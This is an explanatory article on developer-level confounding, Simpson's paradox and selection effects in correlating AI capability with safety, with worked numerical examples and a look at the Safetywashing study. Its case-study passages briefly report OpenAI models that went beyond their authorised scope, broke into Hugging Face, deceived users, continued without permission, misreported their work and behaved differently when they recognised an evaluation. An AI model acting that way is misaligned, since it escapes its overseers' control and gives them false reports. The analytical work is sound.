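# Developer-Level Confounding and Simpson's Paradox in Comparisons of AI Capability and Safety

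## How pooling developers can reverse a correlation

Developer-level confounding can distort comparisons of AI models from several developers. A researcher who wants to know whether more capable models are also safer can collect models from many developers, score each model on capability and safety, and compute the correlation. But developers differ in money, data, staff and habits, and those differences can raise or lower both scores together. The correlation across all the models may then differ from the correlation among any one developer's models. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when the two correlations have opposite signs.

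A capability score is a single number for a model's general ability, usually calculated by combining its results on several benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). A safety trait is a measured tendency, such as refusing harmful requests or answering truthfully, on a scale where higher means safer. A test that counts failures gives the opposite sign for the same behaviour, so the direction of the scale needs checking in every study. The developer is the organisation that trained and released a model. A lineage is a group of one developer's models that share data, code, training methods or weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). A company can have two lineages with little in common, such as small models for phones and large ones for paying customers, so sharing a developer is only a rough indicator of sharing origins.

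One set of models yields three correlations between capability and safety. The pooled correlation is computed across all the models, regardless of who made them. The within-developer correlation is computed among one developer's models, or averaged over several developers. The between-developer correlation compares developers, using each one's average capability and average safety. The pooled correlation is the easiest to compute, but it does not show whether a developer's next model will be safer if the developer makes it more capable, which a company or regulator is likely to ask.

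### Nine models from three developers

Take three imaginary developers with three models each.

| Developer | Capability | Safety | Average capability | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 50, 45, 40 | 2 | 45 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 65, 60, 55 | 5 | 60 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 80, 75, 70 | 8 | 75 |

Within each developer, every extra point of capability goes with 5 fewer points of safety. Each developer's models lie exactly on a line, so the within-developer correlation is −1. The developers' averages show the opposite pattern. From A to B, and again from B to C, average capability rises by 3 points and average safety by 15, so the between-developer slope is +5 and the correlation is +1. A single line fitted through all nine models has a slope of +4, and the pooled correlation is +0.80. Someone who had the nine pairs of scores without the developers' names would correctly report that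 capability and safety are positively correlated across the nine models as a set.

The pooled line can mislead when it is used to forecast one developer's next model. Suppose A is about to release a model with capability 4. The pooled line predicts a safety score of 56, while A's own line predicts 35. B already has a model at capability 4, and it scores 65. A regulator who relied on the pooled line would expect A's new model to score 16 points higher than its last one, but A's own record points to a drop of 5.

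### Where the +4 comes from

To calculate the slope of a least-squares line, we multiply each model's deviation from the average capability by its deviation from the average safety, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared capability deviations. The nine models average 5 on capability and 60 on safety. Their products add up to 240 and their squared capability deviations to 60, so the slope is 240/60 = 4.

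Each of these distances is the model's distance from its developer's average plus that average's distance from the overall average. For instance, A's weakest model is 4 points below the overall average capability because it is 1 point below A's average, which is 3 points below the overall average. Within each developer, the models' distances from that developer's average add up to zero, so the cross-terms cancel and the totals also split into a within-developer part and a between-developer part.

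| Source of variation | Squared capability distances | Products of the distances | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within developers | 6 | −30 | −5 |
| Between developers | 54 | +270 | +5 |
| All nine models | 60 | +240 | +4 |

Differences within developers therefore make up 6/60, or 10%, of the variation in capability, and differences between developers make up the other 90%. With *w* for the within share,

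pooled slope = *w* × within slope + (1 − *w*) × between slope

and for the nine models that is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5 + 4.5 = +4. The rule holds for any grouped data, provided that each developer's average counts in proportion to its number of models. (If the developers' own slopes differ, the within slope is their average, and developers with a wider spread of capability count for more.)

With a slope of −5 within developers and +5 between them, the pooled slope is 5 − 10*w*, which is zero when *w* is 50% and negative when *w* is larger. For example, suppose each developer's models keep their spacing, but the developers move closer together along the same rising line, so that their averages are 4, 5 and 6 on capability and 55, 60 and 65 on safety. The squared distances are now 6 within developers and 6 between them, and the pooled slope is exactly zero. If the developers move any closer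 together, the pooled slope becomes negative, even though the slope within each developer is still −5.

The 50% threshold is specific to these slopes. When the within slope is negative and the between slope is positive, the pooled slope turns negative once *w* exceeds the between slope divided by the difference between the two slopes. With a between slope of +5, *w* would have to exceed 83% if the within slope were −1, but only 20% if it were −20.

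The weights depend only on how capability is spread over the chosen models, so whoever picks the models has a good deal of influence over the sign of the correlation. A study that takes only each developer's most capable model has a within share of zero. In the example, that leaves safety scores of 40, 55 and 70 at capabilities of 3, 6 and 9. These points form a perfect rising line but contain no information about how safety varies with capability within a developer. A study of size ladders (models of different sizes from one lineage, released at about the same time) from a few companies of similar standing would have a high within share, and with the same underlying slopes it would find a negative correlation.

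### What counts as a reversal

In the strict sense, a Simpson's reversal occurs when a pooled association has the opposite sign to the association within every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses a slightly wider definition, which also includes cases where the association is zero either in the pooled data or within every group. But it still requires the pattern to hold in every group. If the association is positive in some groups and negative in the rest, it depends on the group, which is an interaction rather than a Simpson's paradox.

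The nine models make the distinctions easy to see. Keep the capability scores and the developers' averages fixed, and change only the slopes inside the developers:

| Slopes inside A, B, C | Pooled slope | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| −5, −5, −5 | +4.0 | Reversal |
| 0, 0, 0 | +4.5 | A trend appears only on pooling |
| +2, +2, +2 | +4.7 | Same sign, exaggerated |
| −5, 0, +5 | +4.5 | Mixed signs |
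| −5, −5, +5 | +4.3 | Mixed signs, negative on average |

The pooled slope stays near +4.5 in every row. Because 90% of the capability variation lies between developers, the relationship within each developer has little effect on the pooled slope, and no one could tell from it which row produced it.

The last row is the most likely to mislead. Its average within-developer slope is about −1.7 and its pooled slope is +4.3, so an analyst who compares only these two numbers may report a Simpson's reversal. But C's models get safer as they get more capable, so this is not a reversal in the strict sense, which requires every developer's slope to have the opposite sign from the pooled slope.

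Pooling can also weaken a trend without reversing it. Suppose all three developers averaged 60 on safety and kept their internal slopes of −5. The between slope would then be zero, the pooled slope would be −0.5, and the pooled correlation would be −0.32, although each developer's own correlation is −1. A reader might conclude that the relationship is weak or absent. The exaggerated trend in the table's third row also keeps the right sign, but it is still a case of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the amalgamation paradox, the most general form in this family of paradoxes, in which the pooled association lies outside the range of the associations in the groups.

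The same article reports simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009), who generated random tables of yes-or-no data and found reversals in fewer than 3% of them. This low rate is some reason not to presume a reversal wherever there are groups, but it is a weak one for AI models, because developers do not scatter their models randomly over the capability scale.

### Confounders, and a short history

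A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either affecting the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an illustration that has the same shape as the nine models. Several people take an IQ test repeatedly, after different amounts of coffee. Each person does slightly worse with more coffee. But the better-educated people in the example drink more coffee and also score higher, so a line through all the results rises steeply, as if coffee made people clever. Replace each person with a developer, and each sitting of the test with a model, and the structure is that of A, B and C. (A developer's name is of course only a label for the causes behind it, such as investment or safety effort.)

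Pooling can reverse a correlation only if developers differ in both average capability and average safety, and the trend across those averages runs opposite to the trend within each developer. If the developers had equal average capability, *w* would be 100% and the pooled slope would equal the within-developer slope. If they had equal average safety, pooling would dilute the trend without changing its sign.

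George Udny Yule described an effect of this kind in 1903, showing that two attributes can be unrelated in each of two groups but become associated when the records are combined. Simpson's paradox is named after E. H. Simpson, a British statistician. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, made up a medical example with 52 patients. Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients survive (62%) against 4 of 7 untreated (57%). Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%) against 2 of 5 untreated (40%). Treated patients do better in both sexes, but when the tables are combined, half of each group survives (20 of 40 treated and 6 of 12 untreated). This happens because women in the example survive less often and make up a larger share of the treated patients. The association disappears but does not reverse. Simpson distinguished his example from one in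 Maurice Kendall's textbook, where a positive association in one group and a negative one in the other cancel out, which is the mixed-signs case again.

Simpson also applied the same figures to a pack of 52 playing cards, some of which a baby had dirtied. The question was whether a card's colour is associated with its being a court card (a king, queen or knave), and the third variable was whether the card was dirty. Here the combined table, which shows no association, is the sensible one to use, because which cards the baby dirtied has no bearing on how the pack was made. For the patients, the separate tables are the sensible ones, so the figures alone don't determine whether to pool.

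In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl traces the first full sign reversal to a 1934 textbook by Cohen and Nagel, and the word "paradox" to the mathematician Colin Blyth in 1972. He also explains that the right table to use in Simpson's puzzle depends on what causes what, which cannot be determined from the numbers alone. Sex can influence both who gets treated and who recovers, and treatment does not change anyone's sex, so one should compare patients of the same sex. Dirt on a card results from the card's colour and face, so sorting cards by dirt creates an artificial association between the two. By this reasoning, comparing models from the same developer is the natural way to study how added capability affects safety, because a developer's money and methods are in place before it trains a model. Pearl also warns that if other common causes remain,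 neither the pooled nor the separated figures need be correct, and this applies to comparisons of developers too.

Such reversals occur in real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites figures from early in the Covid-19 pandemic in which a larger share of recorded cases were fatal in Italy than in China, even though China's share was larger in every age group.

### Group averages and individuals

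Simpson's example of patients compares pooled figures with within-group figures. A year earlier, in 1950, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* compared correlations between group averages with correlations between individuals. Its author, the American sociologist Robinson, worked in a field that often relied on group averages because it had statistics for districts but not for the people in them. He used the 1930 US census to correlate foreign birth with illiteracy. Across states the correlation was −0.526, so states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy. Across individuals it was +0.118, with about 10% of the foreign-born illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born. Both correlations can be true if immigrants lived mostly in states where the native-born had high literacy.

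Coarser groups widened the discrepancy. When Robinson used the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions instead of the 48 states, the correlation moved to −0.619. He found the same pattern for race and illiteracy, although all three correlations were positive: 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for divisions.

Robinson's individual figure is a pooled correlation, because it covers everyone in the country, and his state figure is a between-group correlation. The contrast between them is not a Simpson's reversal, which sets the pooled correlation against the within-group one. In the nine-model example, the pooled and between-group correlations are both positive, and the within-group correlation is negative. Robinson also gave an equation that relates the three correlations. Rearranged, it gives the pooled correlation as the sum of two terms. The first is the between-group correlation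 multiplied by the square root of the product of the two variables' between-group shares of variation. The second is the within-group correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their within-group shares. In the nine-model example, 90% of the variation in capability and 90% of the variation in safety lie between developers, so the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.80.

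Inferring individual relations from group averages is now called the ecological fallacy. Two economists, Parker and Spinnewijn, in *Explaining the Atomistic versus Ecological Fallacies in SES-Health Gradients*, contrast it with the atomistic fallacy, which is looking only at individuals and missing group-level effects. (SES is socioeconomic status.) They had income and health records for 8.4 million Dutch residents in about 13,300 neighbourhoods. Across neighbourhood averages, an extra 1,000 euros of household income went with a 0.623% lower score on an index of chronic disease. Across all individuals, it went with a 0.257% lower score, or 0.206% with neighbourhood income held fixed. About 88% of the income variation lay within neighbourhoods, and 0.88 × 0.206 + 0.12 × 0.623 comes to 0.256, which matches the pooled estimate to within rounding. The weights are nearly the reverse of those in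 the nine-model example, so the pooled slope stays close to the within-neighbourhood slope and pooling does little harm. In comparisons of AI models, the distortion from pooling likewise depends on the share of capability variation that lies within developers, which anyone with the capability scores can compute.

In the nine-model example, a reader commits the ecological fallacy by seeing that C scores higher than A on both capability and safety and concluding that A's next, more capable model will be safer. A reader commits the atomistic fallacy by seeing that safety falls as capability rises across A's three models and concluding that C must be less safe than A, since C's models are far more capable. That second conclusion is wrong, because C's lowest safety score is 70 and A's highest is 50.

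## How developer differences and release decisions produce the correlation

In the nine-model example, developer C's models are both more capable and safer than developer A's, although extra capability goes with lower safety inside each company. The arithmetic comes out the same whatever put C ahead. But anyone who wants to act on the correlation needs a theory of what produced it, and the usual way to write one down is a causal diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from investment to capability means that if a developer changed its investment, and nothing else changed, the capability of its models would change too. The arrows must never lead round in a circle. A minimal diagram for AI models has three:

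- investment → capability
- investment → safety
- capability → safety

Researchers who correlate capability with safety usually want to know how capability directly affects safety. But investment affects both. Pearl calls the route from capability back to investment and then forward to safety a back-door path, and it creates a correlation even if capability has no effect on safety. A common cause pushes the correlation up if it raises both traits, and down if it raises capability but lowers safety.

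### What separates one developer's models from another's

Investment probably raises the correlation between capability and safety. Money pays for the chips and engineers that make a model capable, and also for people who train it to refuse dangerous requests and then try to break it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of a flagship model, has chapters on topics including jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of its rules), invented facts, deception of users and unplanned communication between agents. It also includes tests by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A laboratory with a dozen staff could hardly do this much testing. But testing alone does not make a model safer, and a rich company can spend everything on capability, in which case investment does not affect safety and adds nothing to the correlation.

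Training data can raise or lower the correlation. A developer that pays for carefully checked text may get a model that reasons better and is also less abusive, which raises it. A developer that uses all the text it can find may give its model more knowledge but also more instructions for making weapons, which lowers it. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also have either effect. A weak model trained on a strong one's answers becomes more capable, and it may also become safer if those answers include refusals and warnings. But a developer that collects only answers to coding and mathematics questions would get the capability without the refusals. According to system card passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2, a pair of models from November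 2026, so it evidently expects competitors to try it.

Release date most likely pushes the correlation up, because later models tend to be more capable and their developers have had more time to work out how to make them safe. It differs from investment in one important way. Companies release their models one after another, so date varies inside every developer, and looking at a single developer's models does not remove it. (A size ladder does, since its models come out together.)

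OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains an example. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra is more capable, but it was also released later, and the announcement credits it to work on both capability and alignment (making a model act as people intend). The 48-point improvement therefore can't be attributed to greater capability, later release or alignment work alone.

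The direction of the trend may even differ between tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. So if safety is plotted against capability, the line through these two models rises on OpenAI's measure of unauthorised behaviour and falls on the institute's.

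A model's release date can also affect its measured safety without affecting its actual safety. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. If later models behave better because they notice they are being tested, their safety scores will rise with release date, and therefore with capability, even if their behaviour outside tests stays the same. Tests that get harder over time have the opposite effect. If testers score each model on the tests in use at its release, later models will look less safe than they would on a fixed scale.

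### The omitted-variable formula

Safety effort means the staff, data, training and testing that a developer devotes to making a model safe. It presumably raises safety. Whether it distorts the correlation between capability and safety depends on how it varies with capability. Rich companies can afford more of both, which can make the relation positive. But if two companies have equal budgets, the chips one of them uses for safety training aren't available for improving capability, so the relation may be negative.

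The size of the distortion follows from a standard formula. Suppose that

safety = *b* × capability + *g* × effort + everything else

where *b* is the true slope, meaning the effect of one more point of capability with effort unchanged, and *g* is the effect of one more point of effort. A researcher who has no data on effort fits a line to capability and safety alone. Its slope is the covariance of capability and safety (the average product of their deviations) divided by the variance of capability. The covariance of capability with *b* × capability is *b* times the variance of capability. Its covariance with *g* × effort is *g* times the covariance of capability and effort. "Everything else" contributes nothing provided that it is unrelated to capability. Dividing by the variance gives

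pooled slope = *b* + *g* × Cov(capability, effort) / Var(capability)

The fraction at the end is the average rise in effort, in points, for each extra point of capability. Econometricians call the whole added term omitted-variable bias.

If *b* = −2 and *g* = 3, then safety = −2 × capability + 3 × effort. If effort also rises one for one with capability, the pooled slope is −2 + 3 × 1 = +1. The researcher would report that safety rises by one point for each point of capability, although it falls by two points when effort is held constant. If effort rose by only two thirds of a point for each point of capability, the slope would be zero and the researcher would find no relationship. If effort fell by half a point, the slope would be −3.5, and the researcher would overstate how much capability reduces safety.

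The nine models' scores all satisfy safety = 25 − 5 × capability + 30 × effort if developer A's effort is 1, B's is 2 and C's is 3. Across the nine models, effort rises on average by 0.3 for each point of capability. Leaving effort out of the comparison therefore biases the slope by 30 × 0.3 = 9, which changes it from −5 to +4.

Investment, data or release date can replace effort in the formula, and the rule for the sign stays the same. Effort is the hardest of these to account for because developers rarely publish it. An outsider knows neither *g* nor the fraction, and can at best calculate how large they would have to be to overturn a result.

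### When the flagship gets more care than the small model

Comparing models from one developer removes the influence of anything that is the same for all of them, but effort often differs between models. A company with three models whose capabilities are 1, 2 and 3 might give them 1, 2 and 3 points of effort, because the flagship attracts the most users and journalists. With *b* = −2 and *g* = 3 as before, the safety scores would be 1, 2 and 3, and the within-developer slope would be +1.

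If every company behaves like this, the pooled slope and the within-developer slopes can all be +1. Every estimate then has the wrong sign for the effect of capability alone, and there is no Simpson's reversal to alert an analyst to the problem. If the company instead reverses its priorities, perhaps because it gives the small model away to schoolchildren, efforts of 3, 2 and 1 produce safety scores of 7, 2 and −3. The slope inside the company is then −5, more than twice the size of the true effect.

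GPT-6.2 is an example of safety effort increasing with capability within one company. OpenAI released two versions, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI judged that Astra reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems, and that Sol did not. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before the company widened Astra's internal use in its programming tool Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. This is only modest evidence of confounding, because monitoring and isolation restrain a model from outside and would not change its answers on a benchmark. According to OpenAI's card, the company's strongest safeguards so far also cover Sol.

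"Bias" may be the wrong word for this example, however. The extra care seems to have been a response to capability, so the arrows run capability → effort → safety. Effort is then a mediator, a step between cause and outcome, and should not be held fixed when estimating capability's overall effect on safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a medical case from Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Comparing only pregnant women, or only women who are not pregnant, would not show whether the pill raises or lowers the risk overall, because it would leave out the pill's effect on pregnancy.

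Suppose that the company whose effort rises one for one with capability does this as a matter of policy. Another point of capability directly lowers safety by 2 points and triggers extra effort that raises it by 3. The slope of +1 is then the correct estimate of how safety changes when the company builds a more capable model in its usual way. The −2 is the change that would occur if it built that model but skipped the additional safety work. Both numbers come from the same formula, and what counts as bias depends on the direction of the causal arrow between capability and effort.

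Researchers sometimes have good reason to estimate the direct effect. A well-known 1975 study of graduate admissions at Berkeley found that the university accepted men at a higher rate than women, but found no bias towards men in any individual department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Department was a mediator because gender influenced which departments people applied to, but comparing applicants within departments was still reasonable because the study was about whether departments discriminated. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that capability itself makes models harder to control has good reason to hold effort fixed, although no one publishes the data on effort needed to do this.

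### Models that never reach the public

A developer also decides which of its models outsiders can test at all. Release is a common effect of capability and safety when both traits influence the decision:

- capability → release ← safety

Unlike a common cause, a common effect creates a correlation between two variables only when someone selects on it. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin flips. Once a witness reports that at least one coin shows tails, a head on one guarantees a tail on the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

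Suppose that capability and safety are independent across all trained models, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Developers release a model only if its capability and safety scores add up to more than zero. The released models then include capable ones that are somewhat unsafe and safe ones that are somewhat weak, but none that are below average on both. Among released models, the correlation between capability and safety is about −0.47.

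The correlation of −0.47 can be derived from the sum and difference of the two scores, each divided by √2. Like the scores themselves, these are independent and have variance 1. The release rule keeps only positive sums, which cuts the variance of the sum to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, and leaves the variance of the difference at 1. The covariance of capability and safety is half the gap between those variances, (0.36 − 1)/2 = −0.32. The variance of each score is half their total, (0.36 + 1)/2 = 0.68. The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance, −0.32/0.68 = −0.47.

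The result depends heavily on the rule.

| Developers release a model if | Correlation among released models |
|---|---|
| capability + safety is above 0 | −0.47 |
| safety is above 0 | 0 |
| safety is above capability | +0.47 |

A release rule that lets capability compensate for poor safety produces a negative correlation between capability and safety, while one that requires more safety from more capable models produces an equally large positive correlation. A minimum safety standard creates no correlation where there was none, but it weakens an existing one. For example, if the correlation among all trained models were −0.5, it would be about −0.33 among those that met the standard.

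OpenAI, for example, said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. However, Mint reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task gets difficult. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off and said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

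Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. A public comparison of the company's flagships can therefore include GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, the model between them. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than GPT-6 Astra and built for more complex work, so it would probably have had a higher capability score. If so, the comparison omits a model that was more capable but less safe than its predecessor, which makes a negative trend within OpenAI harder to find.

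How much harder is unknown. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes. The article also says major developers rarely shelve models on safety grounds. Perhaps few models are missing and the bias is small, or perhaps companies usually drop such models without telling anyone.

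It is also unclear which row of the table OpenAI's decision belongs in. Jain's mention of a bar suggests a minimum standard. But GPT-6.2 Astra met it despite being more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so the standard can't have required each model to do at least as well as the last on every measure. Even the direction of the selection bias can't be determined without knowing the release rule.

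Developers can also fix a model before releasing it. After GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, OpenAI adjusted which risky requests the models refuse. Similarly, doctors sometimes raise the dose of a drug until the patient responds. The patients who respond worst get the highest doses, so higher doses correlate with weaker responses across patients, even though the drug works on everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as the drug-titration paradox.

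A developer that adds effort until each model reaches a target safety score would create the same impression. Its most difficult models would receive the most effort, and all of its models would score near the target regardless of capability. With *b* = −2 and *g* = 3, holding safety constant takes two thirds of a point of additional effort for each additional point of capability, which is the ratio at which the pooled slope is zero. Safety scores can therefore be flat across released models even if capability substantially reduces safety at a given level of effort, because the developer's added effort offsets the reduction.

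### Why no statistic settles whether to pool

Take the nine pairs of scores again, with their labels A, B and C, and consider three accounts of what the labels mean.

If they are companies, as before, comparing models within a company is the right approach. Each additional point of capability then lowers safety by 5 points, if nothing else differs.

Suppose instead that one company made all nine models and that the letters are levels of its safety programme. It puts models with capability 1 to 3 through level A, those with 4 to 6 through level B, and those with 7 to 9 through level C. Within a level, each extra point of capability still lowers safety by 5 points. But the step from capability 3 to capability 4 moves a model up a level and raises its safety from 40 to 65, and safety rises from 50 at capability 1 to 70 at capability 9. Comparisons within levels would badly mislead a manager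 who wanted to know how safety changes with capability under this policy, because they leave out the safety gained by moving up a level.

Or suppose the letters are grades that a rating agency assigns by adding a model's safety score to five times its capability. Every A model totals 55, every B model 85 and every C model 115. Among models with the same total, a more capable model must have a lower safety score. The slope of −5 within each grade is therefore a by-product of the grading, like the correlation between the two coins, and the pooled figures are the ones to use.

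The scores and letters are identical in all three accounts, so no calculation on them can show which account is right. Pearl makes this argument in general form, building on a 1981 paper in which the statisticians Lindley and Novick showed that the same figures could have to be analyzed in opposite ways in two settings. The separate tables gave the correct answer when the third variable was a patient's sex, as in Simpson's example, but the combined table did when it was a plant's height, which depended on the variety being compared. A larger sample would not help, because, as Pearl adds, the corresponding diagrams are observationally equivalent, meaning that each can generate any set of figures that the others can.

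Once a researcher has settled on a diagram, they can use Pearl's back-door criterion to choose which variables to hold fixed when estimating the effect of capability on safety. These variables must not include anything that capability affects, and they must block every path that begins with an arrow pointing into capability. The company label meets both conditions in the first account above, provided that it captures all the common causes. The safety level and the agency's grade both fail because capability helps to determine them. Pearl suggests that doubters test the criterion with a game in which one player simulates data from a diagram, another uses the diagram to guess whether the pooled or the separate figures are correct, and the guess is checked against a simulated randomised trial.

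Controlling for more variables does not reliably bring the answer closer to the truth. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades overall, lower grades among students of the same age, and higher grades again among students of the same age and parental income. In principle, the result could keep reversing indefinitely as variables are added. A study of AI models could likewise find a positive slope overall, a negative one within developers, and a positive one again among models that a developer released in the same year.

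Comparisons within groups can also mislead when the standard for belonging to each group changes over time. The average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, yet it fell among students with every school grade from A+ to C. Schools had begun to mark more generously, so the best students at each grade moved up to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives these figures, warns against concluding that students had got worse. Researchers who sort AI models into tiers such as "frontier" and "mid-range" face this problem in reverse, because the standard for each tier rises and a model considered frontier one year may be considered mid-range the next.

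The encyclopedia describes an objection to Pearl's account of the paradox by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, who imagine two bags of marbles. In each bag, red is more common among the big marbles than among the small ones. If both bags are poured into a box, red can be more common among the small ones. People find this surprising even though nobody has asked what causes what, so confusion about causes cannot fully explain the surprise. This is a fair point about psychology, but they offer no general rule for choosing between the combined and the separate figures, and someone who has to decide between +4 and −5 needs one.

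### Which correlation answers which question

Some questions can be answered without a causal diagram, such as which existing model a hospital should choose. If the hospital has the models' safety scores, it can compare them directly and ignore the correlations. If it knows only how capable the models are, the line fitted to all the models pooled together gives the best linear prediction of safety, because the hospital is choosing from those same models. If it also knows who developed each model, it should use that too. It doesn't need to know why capability and safety are correlated, because it isn't changing any model's capability. When the hospital has to sign a contract with a developer before it picks a model, it should compare the developers' averages, and the between-developer correlation measures whether more capable developers also tend to be safer.

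A forecast of a developer's next model should use the within-developer slope, for the reasons that developer A's planned model illustrated. The forecast also assumes that the developer will keep matching effort to capability as it has so far. In the company whose effort rises one for one with capability, that slope is +1, and it is reliable until the company cuts its safety team or rushes a launch. A regulator who wants to know what happens after such a change needs the −2, which can't be estimated from the company's past releases unless effort and capability sometimes moved separately.

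Market selection can change the average safety of the models in use, even if the models themselves stay the same, as customers drift towards more capable ones. In 1967 George Price, an American population geneticist, formulated an equation for how the average of a trait changes when some members of a population leave more offspring than others. If only reproduction is at work, the change equals the covariance between the number of offspring and the trait, divided by the average number of offspring. For AI models, the number of users can stand in for the number of offspring, and safety for the trait.

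Let each of the nine models start with the same number of users, so that average safety is 60. Then let users redistribute themselves in proportion to capability, which gives the model with capability 9 nine times as many users as the model with capability 1. The average safety of a model in use rises to 65.33. Because the covariance splits into a part between developers and a part within them, so does the change:

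| Level | Covariance of capability and safety | Change in average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Between developers | 30.00 | +6.00 |
| Within developers | −3.33 | −0.67 |
| All nine models | 26.67 | +5.33 |

Each change in average safety is the covariance divided by the average capability, which is 5. Developer C's share of users grows from a third to 53%, while A's shrinks to 13%, and this shift towards the safer company adds 6 points. Within each company, users move towards the more capable and less safe models, which subtracts two thirds of a point.

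The pooled slope is the right one for this question. Multiplying it by the variance of capability and dividing by average capability gives 4 × 6.67 / 5 = 5.33, which is the whole change. An analyst who removed the differences between developers and reported −5 would have wrongly predicted that the market makes AI use less safe.

Biologists use the same split to explain how altruism might evolve. Altruists do worse than selfish individuals within every group, but groups with more altruists do better, so altruists can become more common overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, but warns that selfish individuals eventually take over every group if groups never exchange members and no mutations occur.

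The nine models show a milder version of this. If each model's share of users is repeatedly multiplied by its capability, average safety reaches 68.4 after two rounds and peaks just below 71.7 after seven. By then C has nearly all the users, so further switching between companies can add little to average safety. Users continue to move towards C's most capable model, and the average falls towards that model's score of 70.

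All of this assumes that customers choose models by capability alone and ignore price and safety. The full Price equation has another term for changes in the members of the population, which here would cover a developer that retrains a model or replaces it with a safer one.

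## Studies that pool models from all developers

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability across dozens of models. The title is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. If a benchmark's score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as safety work.

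### How the method works

The calculation starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Ren and colleagues rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. They then run a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. With *z* for a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and *v* for that benchmark's weight,

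capability score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*₁₂*z*₁₂

where the squares of the weights add up to 1. This combination is the first principal component. In online discussion, a reader asked why they hadn't simply averaged the benchmarks. One of the authors replied that the method gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, but expected an average to give much the same results.

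The panel has 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ren and colleagues analysed the two sets separately. The first component captured 78.3% of the variance in benchmark results among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models. If the 12 benchmarks were unrelated, it would still capture roughly 20% by chance with so few models, so a single score summarises each model's results fairly well. Among the chat models, this score ranges from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral.

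They then orient each safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, rank the models by capability and by safety, and compute Spearman's correlation between the two sets of ranks. This correlation depends only on the order of the models. A benchmark with a tiny gap between the best and worst models can therefore get the same correlation as one with a huge gap, so Ren and colleagues also look at how steeply the scores rise.

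They call a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average among the chat models. They also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The results were mostly similar.

### Half the benchmarks follow capability

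About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so MT-Bench's 78.7% appears as 0.787 in this table.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.703 | 0.822 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, graded by a model | 0.642 | 0.787 |
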